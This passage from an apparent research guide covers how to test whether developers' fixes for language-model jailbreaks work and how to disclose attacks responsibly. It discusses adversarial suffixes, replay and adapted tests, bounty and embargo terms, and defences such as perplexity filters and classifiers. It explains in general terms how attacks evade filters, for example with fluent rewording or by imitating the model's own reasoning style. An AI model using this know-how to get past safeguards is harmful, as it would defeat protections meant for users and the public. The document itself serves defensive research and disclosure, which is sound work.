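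The adapted test would also mislead if reported alone. A reader who saw only the 92% and the 74% might think the developer had done very little, when it had stopped nearly every input in the report. Blocking those inputs gives some protection against people who copy published examples and can't run the search themselves.

The fall from 92% to 74% is probably real, although the two intervals overlap. Both tests used the same 50 requests, so the researcher can compare the results request by request. Between 9 and 13 requests must have gone from success to failure, and at most 4 can have gone the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen between 0.4% and 5% of the time, depending on how many requests changed. The researcher needs the result for each request, not just the totals, to calculate the exact probability.

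None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge. The Llama 3 judge in JailbreakBench wrongly counted 11.6% of harmless examples as successful attacks. At that rate, 50 failed attacks would produce about six false successes. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the examples in that test, but both replay successes here could easily be errors, so someone should read them.

Suppose the model also refused three of 50 harmless requests before the fix and four afterwards. The fix would then have done little harm to ordinary users. If refusals had risen from three to 30, the partial fix would have made the model much less useful to them.

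Other combinations of results would point to different explanations.

| Replay test | Adapted test | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The fix doesn't affect this attack or hasn't reached this interface | The snapshot name, the interface and the developer's release date |
| Low | High | The fix blocks the saved inputs but not the method | How the new inputs differ from the old ones |
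| Low | Low | The fix stops the method at this budget, or the attack code has broken | The attack on the open-weight copy, and refusals of harmless requests |
| High | Low | The saved inputs were unusually good, or the new search went badly | Several fresh searches |

When both rates are low, the open-weight copy is the most useful check. If the attack still succeeds there as often as it did originally, the fix probably caused the failures on the hosted model. The harmless requests then help to show whether the model has become better at recognising the attack or now refuses whole topics. Even if both rates are low and there are no extra refusals, the result covers only this method at this budget, and a different method might still exploit the same vulnerability class.

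### Old suffixes on models that nobody had patched

Reused inputs can fail even when there has been no fix. *Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024), posted in June 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes a study of whether different jailbreaks work through similar mechanisms inside a model. Among the jailbreaks tested, adversarial suffixes had a very low success rate on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

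A reader, Jannes Elstner, asked why the rate was only about 3% when the 2023 paper had reported more than 95% for Vicuna. Elstner wondered whether the new study defined success much more strictly. Stricter judges had lowered the rates in other studies, but that was not the cause here. Panickssery replied that they had reused existing suffixes without optimising them again for the model and the request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They ran a new search and corrected both the post and the paper.

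The final version, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reports both results for 352 harmful requests.

| Open-weight model | One reused suffix | Fresh suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 3.1% | 85.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 23.9% | 58.8% |
| MPT 7B | 50.0% | 12.8% |

On Vicuna 13B, the number of successes rose from 11 to 301. Vicuna is a downloadable model whose weights don't change, so a patch can't explain the difference. If it had been a hosted model, a researcher who saw a published success rate above 95% and a new rate of 3% would very likely have concluded that its owner had patched it.

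The comparison between old and new inputs also reflects a difference in attack design. The reused suffix was the same for every request, while each fresh one was tailored to a particular model and request, which makes the attacker's job easier. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap. A researcher running an adapted test should therefore keep the original design, using one suffix for all requests if the first attack did.

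The results for MPT 7B show why both tests are worth running. The reused suffix worked on half the requests and the fresh ones on about an eighth, and Ball and colleagues thought even this was an overestimate. If they had run only the fresh search, they would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the model was to suffixes.

The error could also have affected Ball and colleagues' main analysis, which they built on jailbreaks that work. With only the 3% result, they would have had good reason to leave suffix attacks out of the analysis of Vicuna 13B. In the corrected version, they include suffix attacks and find that these affect the model similarly to the other jailbreaks.

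### JailbreakBench as a store of attack inputs

A replay test needs the original inputs, which many jailbreak papers don't publish. Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared handwritten jailbreaks, had gone offline by the time Chao and colleagues wrote their paper. They built a public repository as part of JailbreakBench so other researchers could reuse the exact inputs.

For each request, the repository stores the complete input, the model's reply and the judge's verdict. It also records how many queries the attack made in total, how many it needed before it succeeded, and how much text it used. A separate entry lists the attack's settings. A researcher can load all this with one line of code, then use a second command to send the stored inputs to another model and score its replies. The standard set-up uses a temperature of zero and limits replies to 150 tokens. Entries on the public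 leaderboard include the date of the test.

Other researchers can submit attacks to the benchmark. The maintainers suggest including results for Vicuna and Llama-2, so that every attack can be compared with the others on at least two fixed models. They don't let submitters use its judge while developing an attack, because a search could find prompts that fool the judge without getting any real help from the model. They also reserve the right to check entries by hand.

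Chao and colleagues report that soon after the repository's release, the success rate of its stored suffixes on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". The rate had been 47% on GPT-3.5 and only 4% on GPT-4, so the fall must have been mainly on GPT-3.5. They don't report a new search for suffixes after the fall, so we can't tell from this figure whether new ones would have worked. Kumar and colleagues succeeded with newly generated suffixes on a later GPT-3.5 snapshot, which suggests that they would have.

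Another entry shows how hard it is to recognise a patch from a replay alone. A popular role-play template from Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama-2. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so well known. They may be right, but the template also failed on Llama-2, which OpenAI doesn't control. Some models resist a given input from the start, so a researcher needs a result from before the supposed patch to tell whether the model changed.

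### Rebuilding attacks from papers

A replay test needs only stored inputs, but an adapted test needs working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates writing that code. One language model reads a paper and plans the program, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. If the original researchers released code, the system uses it to fill in details the paper leaves out. The system takes 28 minutes on average to produce an attack that others can run.

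Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, eight of them using only the paper that described the attack, and tested each under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

That average makes the reproductions look more exact than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 too high. Six of the 30 were off by more than ten points. The procedure also biases the results slightly upward, because the system retried an attack when its rate was more than ten points below the published one, but not when it was too high. Without those retries, the average would have been roughly two points lower.

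This accuracy is good enough for most purposes, and easily enough to tell a 74% success rate from a 4% one. But it isn't enough to attribute a fall of 10 or 15 points to a patch when the second test uses rebuilt code, because the rebuilt version may just be a little worse than the original. Fang and colleagues also identify their hosted targets by names such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, without snapshot dates, so some of the gaps may come from changes in the models.

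Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks built with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% for versions built from the paper alone and 86.3% for those built with the code. The original papers reported an average of 77.0%. One attack gained almost 49 percentage points with the code. The code mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and rules for retrying. A researcher who keeps only a written description of the method may later see a rebuilt attack fail for reasons unrelated to the developer's fix.

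Jailbreak Foundry's second purpose is to run many attacks under one protocol. Published rates often look comparable when they aren't, as in these three examples from Fang and colleagues.

| Attack | Published success rate | Test requests | Model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | AdvBench | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Past-Tense | 88.0% | JailbreakBench | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Mousetrap | 87.0% | JailbreakBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |

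AdvBench is the set of forbidden requests from the 2023 suffix paper. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues use the first two rows as an example of rates that readers can't compare directly, even though both rows have the same judge. QueryAttack and Mousetrap differ in the requests, the model and the judge, so the five-point gap between them doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on the same ten models so that the results could be compared, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates varied widely even on a single model. On GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one reached 94%. A developer that tested a fix against one of the six that never succeeded would learn almost nothing about the model's other weaknesses.

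Under the shared protocol, each attack still keeps the number of tries and the amount of searching from its own paper. Fang and colleagues chose this to stay faithful to the originals, and they report each attack's resource use separately. By the standard that Chouldechova and colleagues propose, however, a ranking of the 30 attacks would still mix stronger methods with those that try or search more. Comparing one attack across two versions of a model avoids this problem because the attack's budget stays the same.

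Using GPT-4o as the judge is convenient, but the results could be hard to extend once OpenAI changes or retires that model. The system does save the settings and result for every request, so a later team could rescore the old replies with a new judge. It can't yet rebuild attacks that need access to a model's gradients, such as the original 2023 suffix search. For those attacks, researchers still depend on code that earlier researchers kept.

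## Reporting an attack: whom to tell, how long to wait, what to hold back

After recording an attack, a researcher has to decide where to report it. Some companies pay for jailbreaks on condition that the finder keeps them secret, which rules out a paper. Others take reports by email or have no proper route for jailbreaks. Anyone who hopes to publish should read the terms before sending a report, and preferably before testing starts.

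### Where to send a report

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only through private programs. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and invited researchers to apply for separate campaigns on particular harms. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological risks into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. A researcher earns that reward by finding a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

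The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, in the version that ran from April, put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. Because the NDA covers findings, a researcher could leave every prompt out of a paper and still need OpenAI's permission to describe the weakness.

Anthropic has several reporting routes, with very different terms. Its private jailbreak bounty is about as strict as OpenAI's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote a rule that participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. For one round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company challenged researchers to break safety classifiers that it had not yet deployed, so outsiders could not have reproduced a success rate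 from that round.

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for companies, around the time it restored access to Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and the finder may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The finder may also tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

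The program came with a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score combines how much further a jailbreak takes attackers than their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so a researcher can raise the severity of a finding by publishing it. Scoring availability this way makes sense as a measure of present danger, but a low score during an embargo does not guarantee that the paper will be harmless.

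For other jailbreaks, Anthropic offers only an email address. The May 2026 rules of its general bug bounty and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, both put jailbreaks out of scope but include a request to email them in, each to a different address. For ordinary security bugs, Anthropic supports the finder's right to publish in both documents, asks to coordinate the timing, and promises not to sue people who follow the rules in good faith. It is unclear whether any of this protects someone who emails a jailbreak, since jailbreaks are out of scope.

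Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. However, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google does accept reports of three of the four categories of prompt attack it recognises. It sends reports of the fourth, content violations, to separate channels, and most jailbreaks would fall into that category.

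Google says it relies on the reporting tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In 2023, TechTarget quoted a similar explanation from OpenAI, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

The 2023 suffixes partly support both sides. The chatbot companies blocked the published strings within days, but the method kept producing new ones. Google is probably right that a lasting fix takes a long time. But a quick partial fix protects people in the meantime, and a company can't build one without a report that explains the attack.

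Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's reporting tools, a thumbs-down button that lets users label a reply as offensive or unsafe and a form for reporting illegal content. Both deal with individual replies and have no place to describe a jailbreak method that works on many requests. SpaceXAI does give an email address for safety problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

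### What the critics want changed

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the reporting process well and have a stake in changing it. Even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at the companies, finds that developers dispute the severity of what it reports and set their own timetables for fixes.

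They object mainly to the NDAs. They accept that a company needs time to fix a dangerous jailbreak before attackers learn of it, but they think the present terms do more to protect companies' reputations than to allow time for a fix. The terms also cause trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If a researcher reports it through one company's bounty, the NDA may prevent the researcher from warning the others.

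Critics also object that companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished standards. A developer that advertises how well its models withstand attacks has a reason to underrate a successful one. Researchers outside the bounty programs also face legal risk, since testing for harmful output usually breaks the company's terms of use.

A more speculative explanation for unanswered reports is legal risk. A written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues the company for negligence, so its lawyers may prefer not to create one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that AI companies worry about liability in general, but they have no direct evidence that this worry explains any particular silence, which could also be due to an overworked safety team.

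They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected companies at any time
- publish the standard for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year and on many kinds of harm
- share jailbreak data and defences with one another regularly

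One longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and set a limited embargo. It would also pay rewards and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

Narrower NDAs would help research papers most, and each company could adopt them on its own. Published repair times would also be valuable, because outsiders have had to guess them, as with the 2023 suffixes. The clearinghouse has a more serious drawback because it would hold working attacks on unpatched systems. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of this kind could attract attackers.

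### How FLARE-AI passes a report to CERT

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University already does much of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. It has taken reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on an embargo, and publishes an advisory once fixes are out. CERT has handled at least one jailbreak, known as "Inception", that worked on several companies' chatbots, but few AI researchers know they can report attacks to it.

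Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, partly to make this connection. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the finder has already published or is about to, but only CERT and Google asked for this on their forms.

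The FLARE-AI reporting form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Most jailbreaks could be used with bad intentions, so the form then adds questions about misuse. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

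The reporter then fills in six to 30 fields, including the affected system. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. It keeps no copy by default, so the reporter can download the file and handle everything else privately.

If the reporter decides to send the report, FLARE-AI uses the name of the affected model to list possible recipients. These can include the developer, other developers whose models may share the flaw, CERT and public incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report through a direct software connection or to an official email address. CERT can then contact the companies and coordinate the embargo as it would for a software bug. A researcher who wants an embargo should wait until it ends to send the report to public databases.

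The tool saves reporters from entering the same details on many forms, but it can't make a company answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave date its release to July 2026, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A single successful prompt may not persuade a developer. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. A panel from the model's safety program received 200 reports and found that judging each one was like a small peer review. The most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence that the failure was systematic.

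The panel began by paying $50 for interesting single prompts, but it received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying for single examples of them after the first day. To earn the larger bounty of $500, participants had to show a more general failure. The change annoyed one security engineer, who then learned to collect better evidence and left with $2,350. To judge a report, a developer needs the same full record that a researcher keeps for a paper, including the many requests and failed attempts.

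### Why 90 days is an awkward fit

In software security, researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, for example, gives companies 90 days and, if the patch comes in time, normally waits another 30 so that users can install it. CERT usually allows 45 days. A fixed date gives the company time to work and a reason to finish, since the researchers will publish the details either way.

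These periods may change as AI tools find software flaws faster and more cheaply. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the company's framework for such flaws as something it is still working towards.

Unlike most software bugs, a universal jailbreak may work on models from half a dozen companies, which makes a single deadline hard to set. One company might block it in two weeks, another in four months, and a third might never reply. A researcher who publishes after 90 days exposes the slower companies' models to the attack, but waiting for every company to fix it lets any one of them prevent publication by doing nothing.

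It is also hard to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. A software company can usually correct the faulty code and check that the flaw is gone, but a model developer's filter may block only the reported inputs. Once the paper is published, readers can use its description to invent variants the developer has never seen.

When a developer updates a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once, so the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches are unnecessary. With an open-weight model, the developer can improve the next release but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication gives the owners of those copies time to add their own filters, if somebody warns them, but it doesn't fix the old model.

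Researchers can reasonably agree on a fixed waiting period with all the companies at the start, and extend it only for a company that is visibly working on a fix. They can still publish a general description on time and hold back the inputs that make the attack work for longer.

### A 90-day embargo in practice

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues followed the software custom for reporting flaws almost exactly with the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When asked to repeat one word forever, ChatGPT would sometimes stop and produce passages it had memorised from its training data, some with people's contact details. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Like a jailbreak, the attack got around the training that normally controls what the model produces, though it wasn't quite a jailbreak in the sense of getting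 help with a forbidden request.

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes a flaw in ChatGPT that the team found in July 2023. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. Companies had only a few days' notice of the suffix attack published that summer. Of the hosted models the team tested, only ChatGPT was vulnerable to this version of their attack. The longer embargo was therefore easier to arrange, because they had to deal with only one company.

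Almost a year after the technique was published, one product was still vulnerable to it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried it on 17 popular AI web applications, with results as of 10 November 2024. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports a 2.4% success rate for leaking training data this way. The team made 25 attempts on each application, 425 in all, so about ten succeeded. All of them were on a single application, which leaked data on roughly 40% of attempts. The average therefore understates the problem in that application and overstates it in the others.

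Unit 42 concluded that the technique no longer works on most products, which goes slightly beyond the evidence for many of them. The team had no earlier results for the 17 applications, and some may never have been vulnerable. It suggested that products built on older or private models could still be at risk, which would explain why one application was still vulnerable. The 90-day embargo gave OpenAI time to act but didn't help the company behind that application, which nobody had warned. A longer embargo probably wouldn't have helped either, since the application was still vulnerable long after the details were public.

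Unit 42 withheld the product names to avoid giving a false impression of particular companies. That was considerate, but it means users of the vulnerable application can't find out that they are affected, and other researchers can't check whether its owner has fixed it.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

Not every failure of a model's safety training needs an embargo. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. In most cases, the policy gives developers a right to advance notice only of security vulnerabilities.

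Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a feasible, specific technical fix. Most weaknesses in a model's safeguards fall outside this definition, but Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, but will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers if the flaw may affect their models too.

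Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, such as flattery of users, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of mental health. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for instance, attackers gain little from learning about it, and an embargo would only keep users from finding out and switching to a safer product.

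The distinction is useful, but universal jailbreaks are hard to place on the security side of it. Transluce's test for advance notice requires a specific, feasible fix, and Google and OpenAI have both argued that jailbreaks tend not to have one. A filter that stops the reported attack might count as a fix, even if it leaves the vulnerability class in place. Unless something like that counts, the most dangerous jailbreaks would fail the test.

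Transluce also reserves the right to give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or that have retaliated against researchers before. This gives developers a reason to adopt such a policy. But withholding notice puts the developer's users and anyone an attacker might harm most at risk, so the exception is easier to defend for minor flaws than for a jailbreak that helps with weapons.

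Transluce may also withhold some of its attack strings from the developer so that it can check the fix later. Suppose a researcher has 50 working inputs, reports 30 and withholds 20. If the 30 stop working and most of the 20 still succeed, the developer has probably blocked the reported inputs one by one. If both groups fail, the fix is at least somewhat broader. Withholding inputs leaves the developer with fewer examples to learn from, so the reported set should include every type of input the researcher has found.

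### Full release, partial release or delay

Researchers who release everything, including the working inputs, let others check the result and rerun it on later models. They also give every developer, including those they never thought to contact, the material to build a defence. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", the 2023 suffix attack paper, adds that determined attackers could have found the method anyway. The objection is that less determined attackers could not have found it, but can copy a working input from a paper in seconds.

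Leaving out the working inputs prevents readers from copying the attack directly, and the paper can still explain the general weakness, give the success rate and identify the models. But a good description gives readers much of what they need to rebuild the attack. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from papers alone were weaker than versions built with the original code, but on average they still worked on most requests. Partial release therefore stops casual misuse better than it stops a capable team. It also makes the results harder to check, because other researchers have to rebuild the attack too.

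Delaying full release keeps its benefits and removes much of the danger, provided that the fix works and reaches every affected system. Delay suits an attack on one hosted model whose owner responds to reports. If the attack also works on open-weight models, the inputs could be just as dangerous after years of waiting, so withholding them makes more sense.

The most detailed rules on what to withhold come from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model, results for each type of harm pooled across models, the scoring rubric and the error rates of its automated judge. It withholds the prompts, the templates,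 the code and the names of the attacks.

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for holding back attack material. Attackers could use it, and developers could train their models on it, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer. The benchmark's attacks all come from published work or community submissions, so determined attackers can already find similar ones. Preventing misuse therefore seems a weaker reason here than keeping the scores meaningful, though it would matter much more for a new attack.

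Nobody can take back a result after publishing it, so Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They expect never to publish results for individual models on weapons that kill indiscriminately. For most other harms, they plan to publish them once they can give proper margins of error. They can't do that yet because their judge makes too many mistakes and each type of harm has only 24 requests.

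MLCommons publishes its figures but keeps the complete evidence, including the prompts, replies, human labels and scores, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Maple and colleagues recommend that such a record also include the test settings, timestamps and exact model identifiers. For papers, they suggest confidential appendices, secure evidence stores and third-party checks, which would let a reviewer inspect a working attack that readers can't see.

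So far, Maple and colleagues mention only one such check, in which a member organisation reviewed the attack code. A review by an outsider would be more convincing. MLCommons also decides who gets access, so a sceptic has to rely on its judgement about whom to trust. Even so, a record that an auditor can open is much better evidence than a researcher's assurance that the attack once worked.

A researcher who delays publication may worry that someone else will publish the same attack first. Posting a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, offers some protection. Anyone with the same file will get the same fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Anthropic publishes hashes of the software flaws it reports to open-source projects and reveals the details later. A jailbreak researcher could post the hash of a full report on the day of sending it, then release a redacted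 version and let an auditor check the original. The file should include some random text so that a rival can't work out the contents of a short report by hashing guesses.

### A sample calendar

The following hypothetical calendar assumes a 90-day embargo and a conference with deadlines spaced as they were for ICLR in 2025. Day 0 is the day the researchers report the attack.

| Day | Embargo | Paper |
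|---|---|---|
| −14 to −1 | Save the full record, test an open-weight model and read each company's terms | Draft the methods and results |
| 0 | Report to every affected company, state the planned publication date and post a hash | |
| 7 | Contact CERT about any company that has not replied | |
| 30 | Run the first replay test | |
| 45 | | Submit the paper without working inputs |
| 60 | Run the second replay test and ask each company about its progress | |
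| 78 | | Reviews arrive |
| 80 to 89 | Test the held-back inputs and run the adapted test | Draft the reply to the reviewers |
| 90 | Embargo ends | Post a preprint, if the conference allows it |
| 102 | | Last day to add results to the submission |
| 158 | | Decision |
| 209 | Run a last replay test shortly before this date | Final version due |

The researchers report the attack 45 days before the submission deadline so that the embargo ends with 12 days left to revise the paper and add what happened after the fix. If they had reported it on the day of the deadline, the embargo would have ended 33 days after revisions closed, and the reviewers would have had to decide without those results.

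An NDA can make this calendar impossible to follow. Submitting a paper discloses the findings to editors and reviewers, so researchers in OpenAI's biological program would need the company's consent before day 45. Anthropic's terms for ordinary security bugs raise a similar problem, because they ask finders not to tell third parties even that a flaw exists until the company gives written notice. Researchers should request permission for confidential peer review in the first report, while they still have six weeks to get an answer.

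Reviewers may also work for one of the affected companies or for a competitor, so authors have good reason to keep working inputs out of the submission during the embargo. If reviewers need to see the inputs, authors can ask the conference whether one person without a conflict of interest could inspect them separately.

Reporting an attack can also compromise anonymous review, because the company knows who sent the report. An employee who reviews the paper might recognise the attack and identify the authors. The authors can reduce this risk by telling the conference organisers, in confidence, which companies they have notified. They can also ask those companies to delay public thanks until after the decision on day 158. In the paper, they can say that they notified the developers on day 0, but leave out the report number and any quotes from the emails.

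The preprint posted on day 90 could also identify its authors. ICLR allowed authors to post a preprint during review, but a conference with stricter rules might require them to wait for the decision. In that case, they could ask CERT to publish an advisory without their names so that users are warned on time.

If a company asks for more time on day 85, the authors can postpone the preprint and keep the paper under review. They can still add the retest results by day 102, described in general terms, if the company agrees. They can publish the working inputs in the final version on day 209, or leave them with an auditor if the attack still works then.

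## What a fix removes and what it leaves

When a company tells a researcher it has fixed a jailbreak, it may have added one line to a block list or retrained its model. The kind of fix determines how soon it arrives, how many harmless requests it blocks, and which variants of the attack still work.

### Blocking known strings

The narrowest fix compares each input with a list of known attacks and rejects any match. It needs no training, so a developer can deploy it within hours of a report. The blocks that the chatbot companies introduced within five days of the 2023 suffix paper were probably of this kind. Blocking nonsense suffixes barely affects ordinary users, who have little reason to type them. Blocking handwritten jailbreaks does slightly more harm, since it can stop someone who pastes one in to ask how it works.

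A filter that matches the exact suffix fails once the attacker changes a single character. The developer can catch careless copies by making the filter ignore spaces and capitalization, or by having it search for a distinctive fragment. But a newly generated suffix usually shares no fragment with the old one. A test that replays the old suffix would then show a success rate near zero, while a test adapted to the filter might show the original rate.

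### Filtering unnatural text

Automated search tends to produce strings that no person would write, and a developer can filter for that property instead of listing the strings. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)])

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose ordinary prose scores 20 and a suffix scores 5,000. If a 20-token suffix follows 200 tokens of prose, the whole message scores only about 33, because the prose dilutes the suffix. The filter therefore works better if it scores short stretches of the message separately.

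A developer could probably set up this filter in days, since it needs only a small language model, a threshold and some testing on ordinary traffic. Unlike a block list, it should also stop new nonsense suffixes. The filter that Chao and colleagues tested stopped nearly all of the suffix attacks on Vicuna. But a strict threshold will also reject legitimate inputs, such as program code, part numbers and text in languages the small model handles poorly.

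Attacks in fluent prose get through this filter. Piercosma Bisconti, who worked on a jailbreak that used poetry, said that rewriting a request in nearly any style can get it past the guardrails, according to The Spokesman-Review. An attacker can also change the automated search to favour readable text. A researcher who reruns the old search against the filter may therefore find nothing, although a slightly different search would succeed.

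### Training the model to refuse

The developer can also collect attacks that worked, pair each with a refusal, and train the model further on the pairs. This training is meant to make the model resist those attacks and similar ones. Some companies now produce the attacks automatically by using one language model to attack another. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, an MIT Technology Review article, gives OpenAI's GPT-Red as an example.

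Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher quoted in the article, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and no list is exhaustive. Cui's work with Charles Ye and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarises, provides an example of what a list can miss. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which is the model's own reasoning, but the team found that models rely more on how the text sounds. If an attacker imitates the style of the model's reasoning, the model may therefore treat the attacker's words as its own conclusions. When the team reworded these attacks to remove that style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

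A model trained on a hundred attacks of this kind might learn to distrust those hundred and still confuse its own reasoning with the user's text. Cui's objection has limits, though, because refusal training generalises to some extent. Models refuse many requests that no trainer wrote down. Only an adapted test can show how far the training generalises from a particular set of attacks.

Retraining a model to fix a jailbreak is slow. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, note that retraining a leading model is expensive, so the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. Customers who use a dated snapshot don't get the fix until they move to a newer one. Retraining can also make a model refuse too much, and correcting that is harder than adjusting a filter's threshold.

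For open-weight models, though, retraining has an advantage over every other fix described here. Anyone who downloads the new version gets the fix with it, but they can leave out a separate filter.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as allowed or forbidden. An input classifier reads the user's message and can reject it before the main model starts. An output classifier reads the reply.

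Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper that Willison quotes, describes a system that uses both. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and generates more examples. The output classifier scores the reply after every token and can stop it partway through. The main targets are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

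The paper reports that the classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That means 3,800 more requests refused per million, most of them presumably harmless. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the danger, and it seems reasonable for making nerve agents harder to produce but not for stopping rude jokes.

An input classifier should stop attacks that resemble its training examples, even when the wording differs. An output classifier can stop a much wider range of attacks because it checks the reply, so it can catch a recognisable recipe for a weapon however the request was phrased. It is weaker when the reply disguises its content or when the attacker collects the answer in small pieces that each look innocent.

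A classifier can also hide that the model hasn't changed. Even if the attack fails in both the replay test and the adapted test, the main model might still comply with every request if the classifier let it through. Usually only the developer can switch off the classifier to check.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who disagree with Google about whether jailbreaks take a long time to fix, argue that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. The best-known evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, so a developer should watch for them and react quickly.

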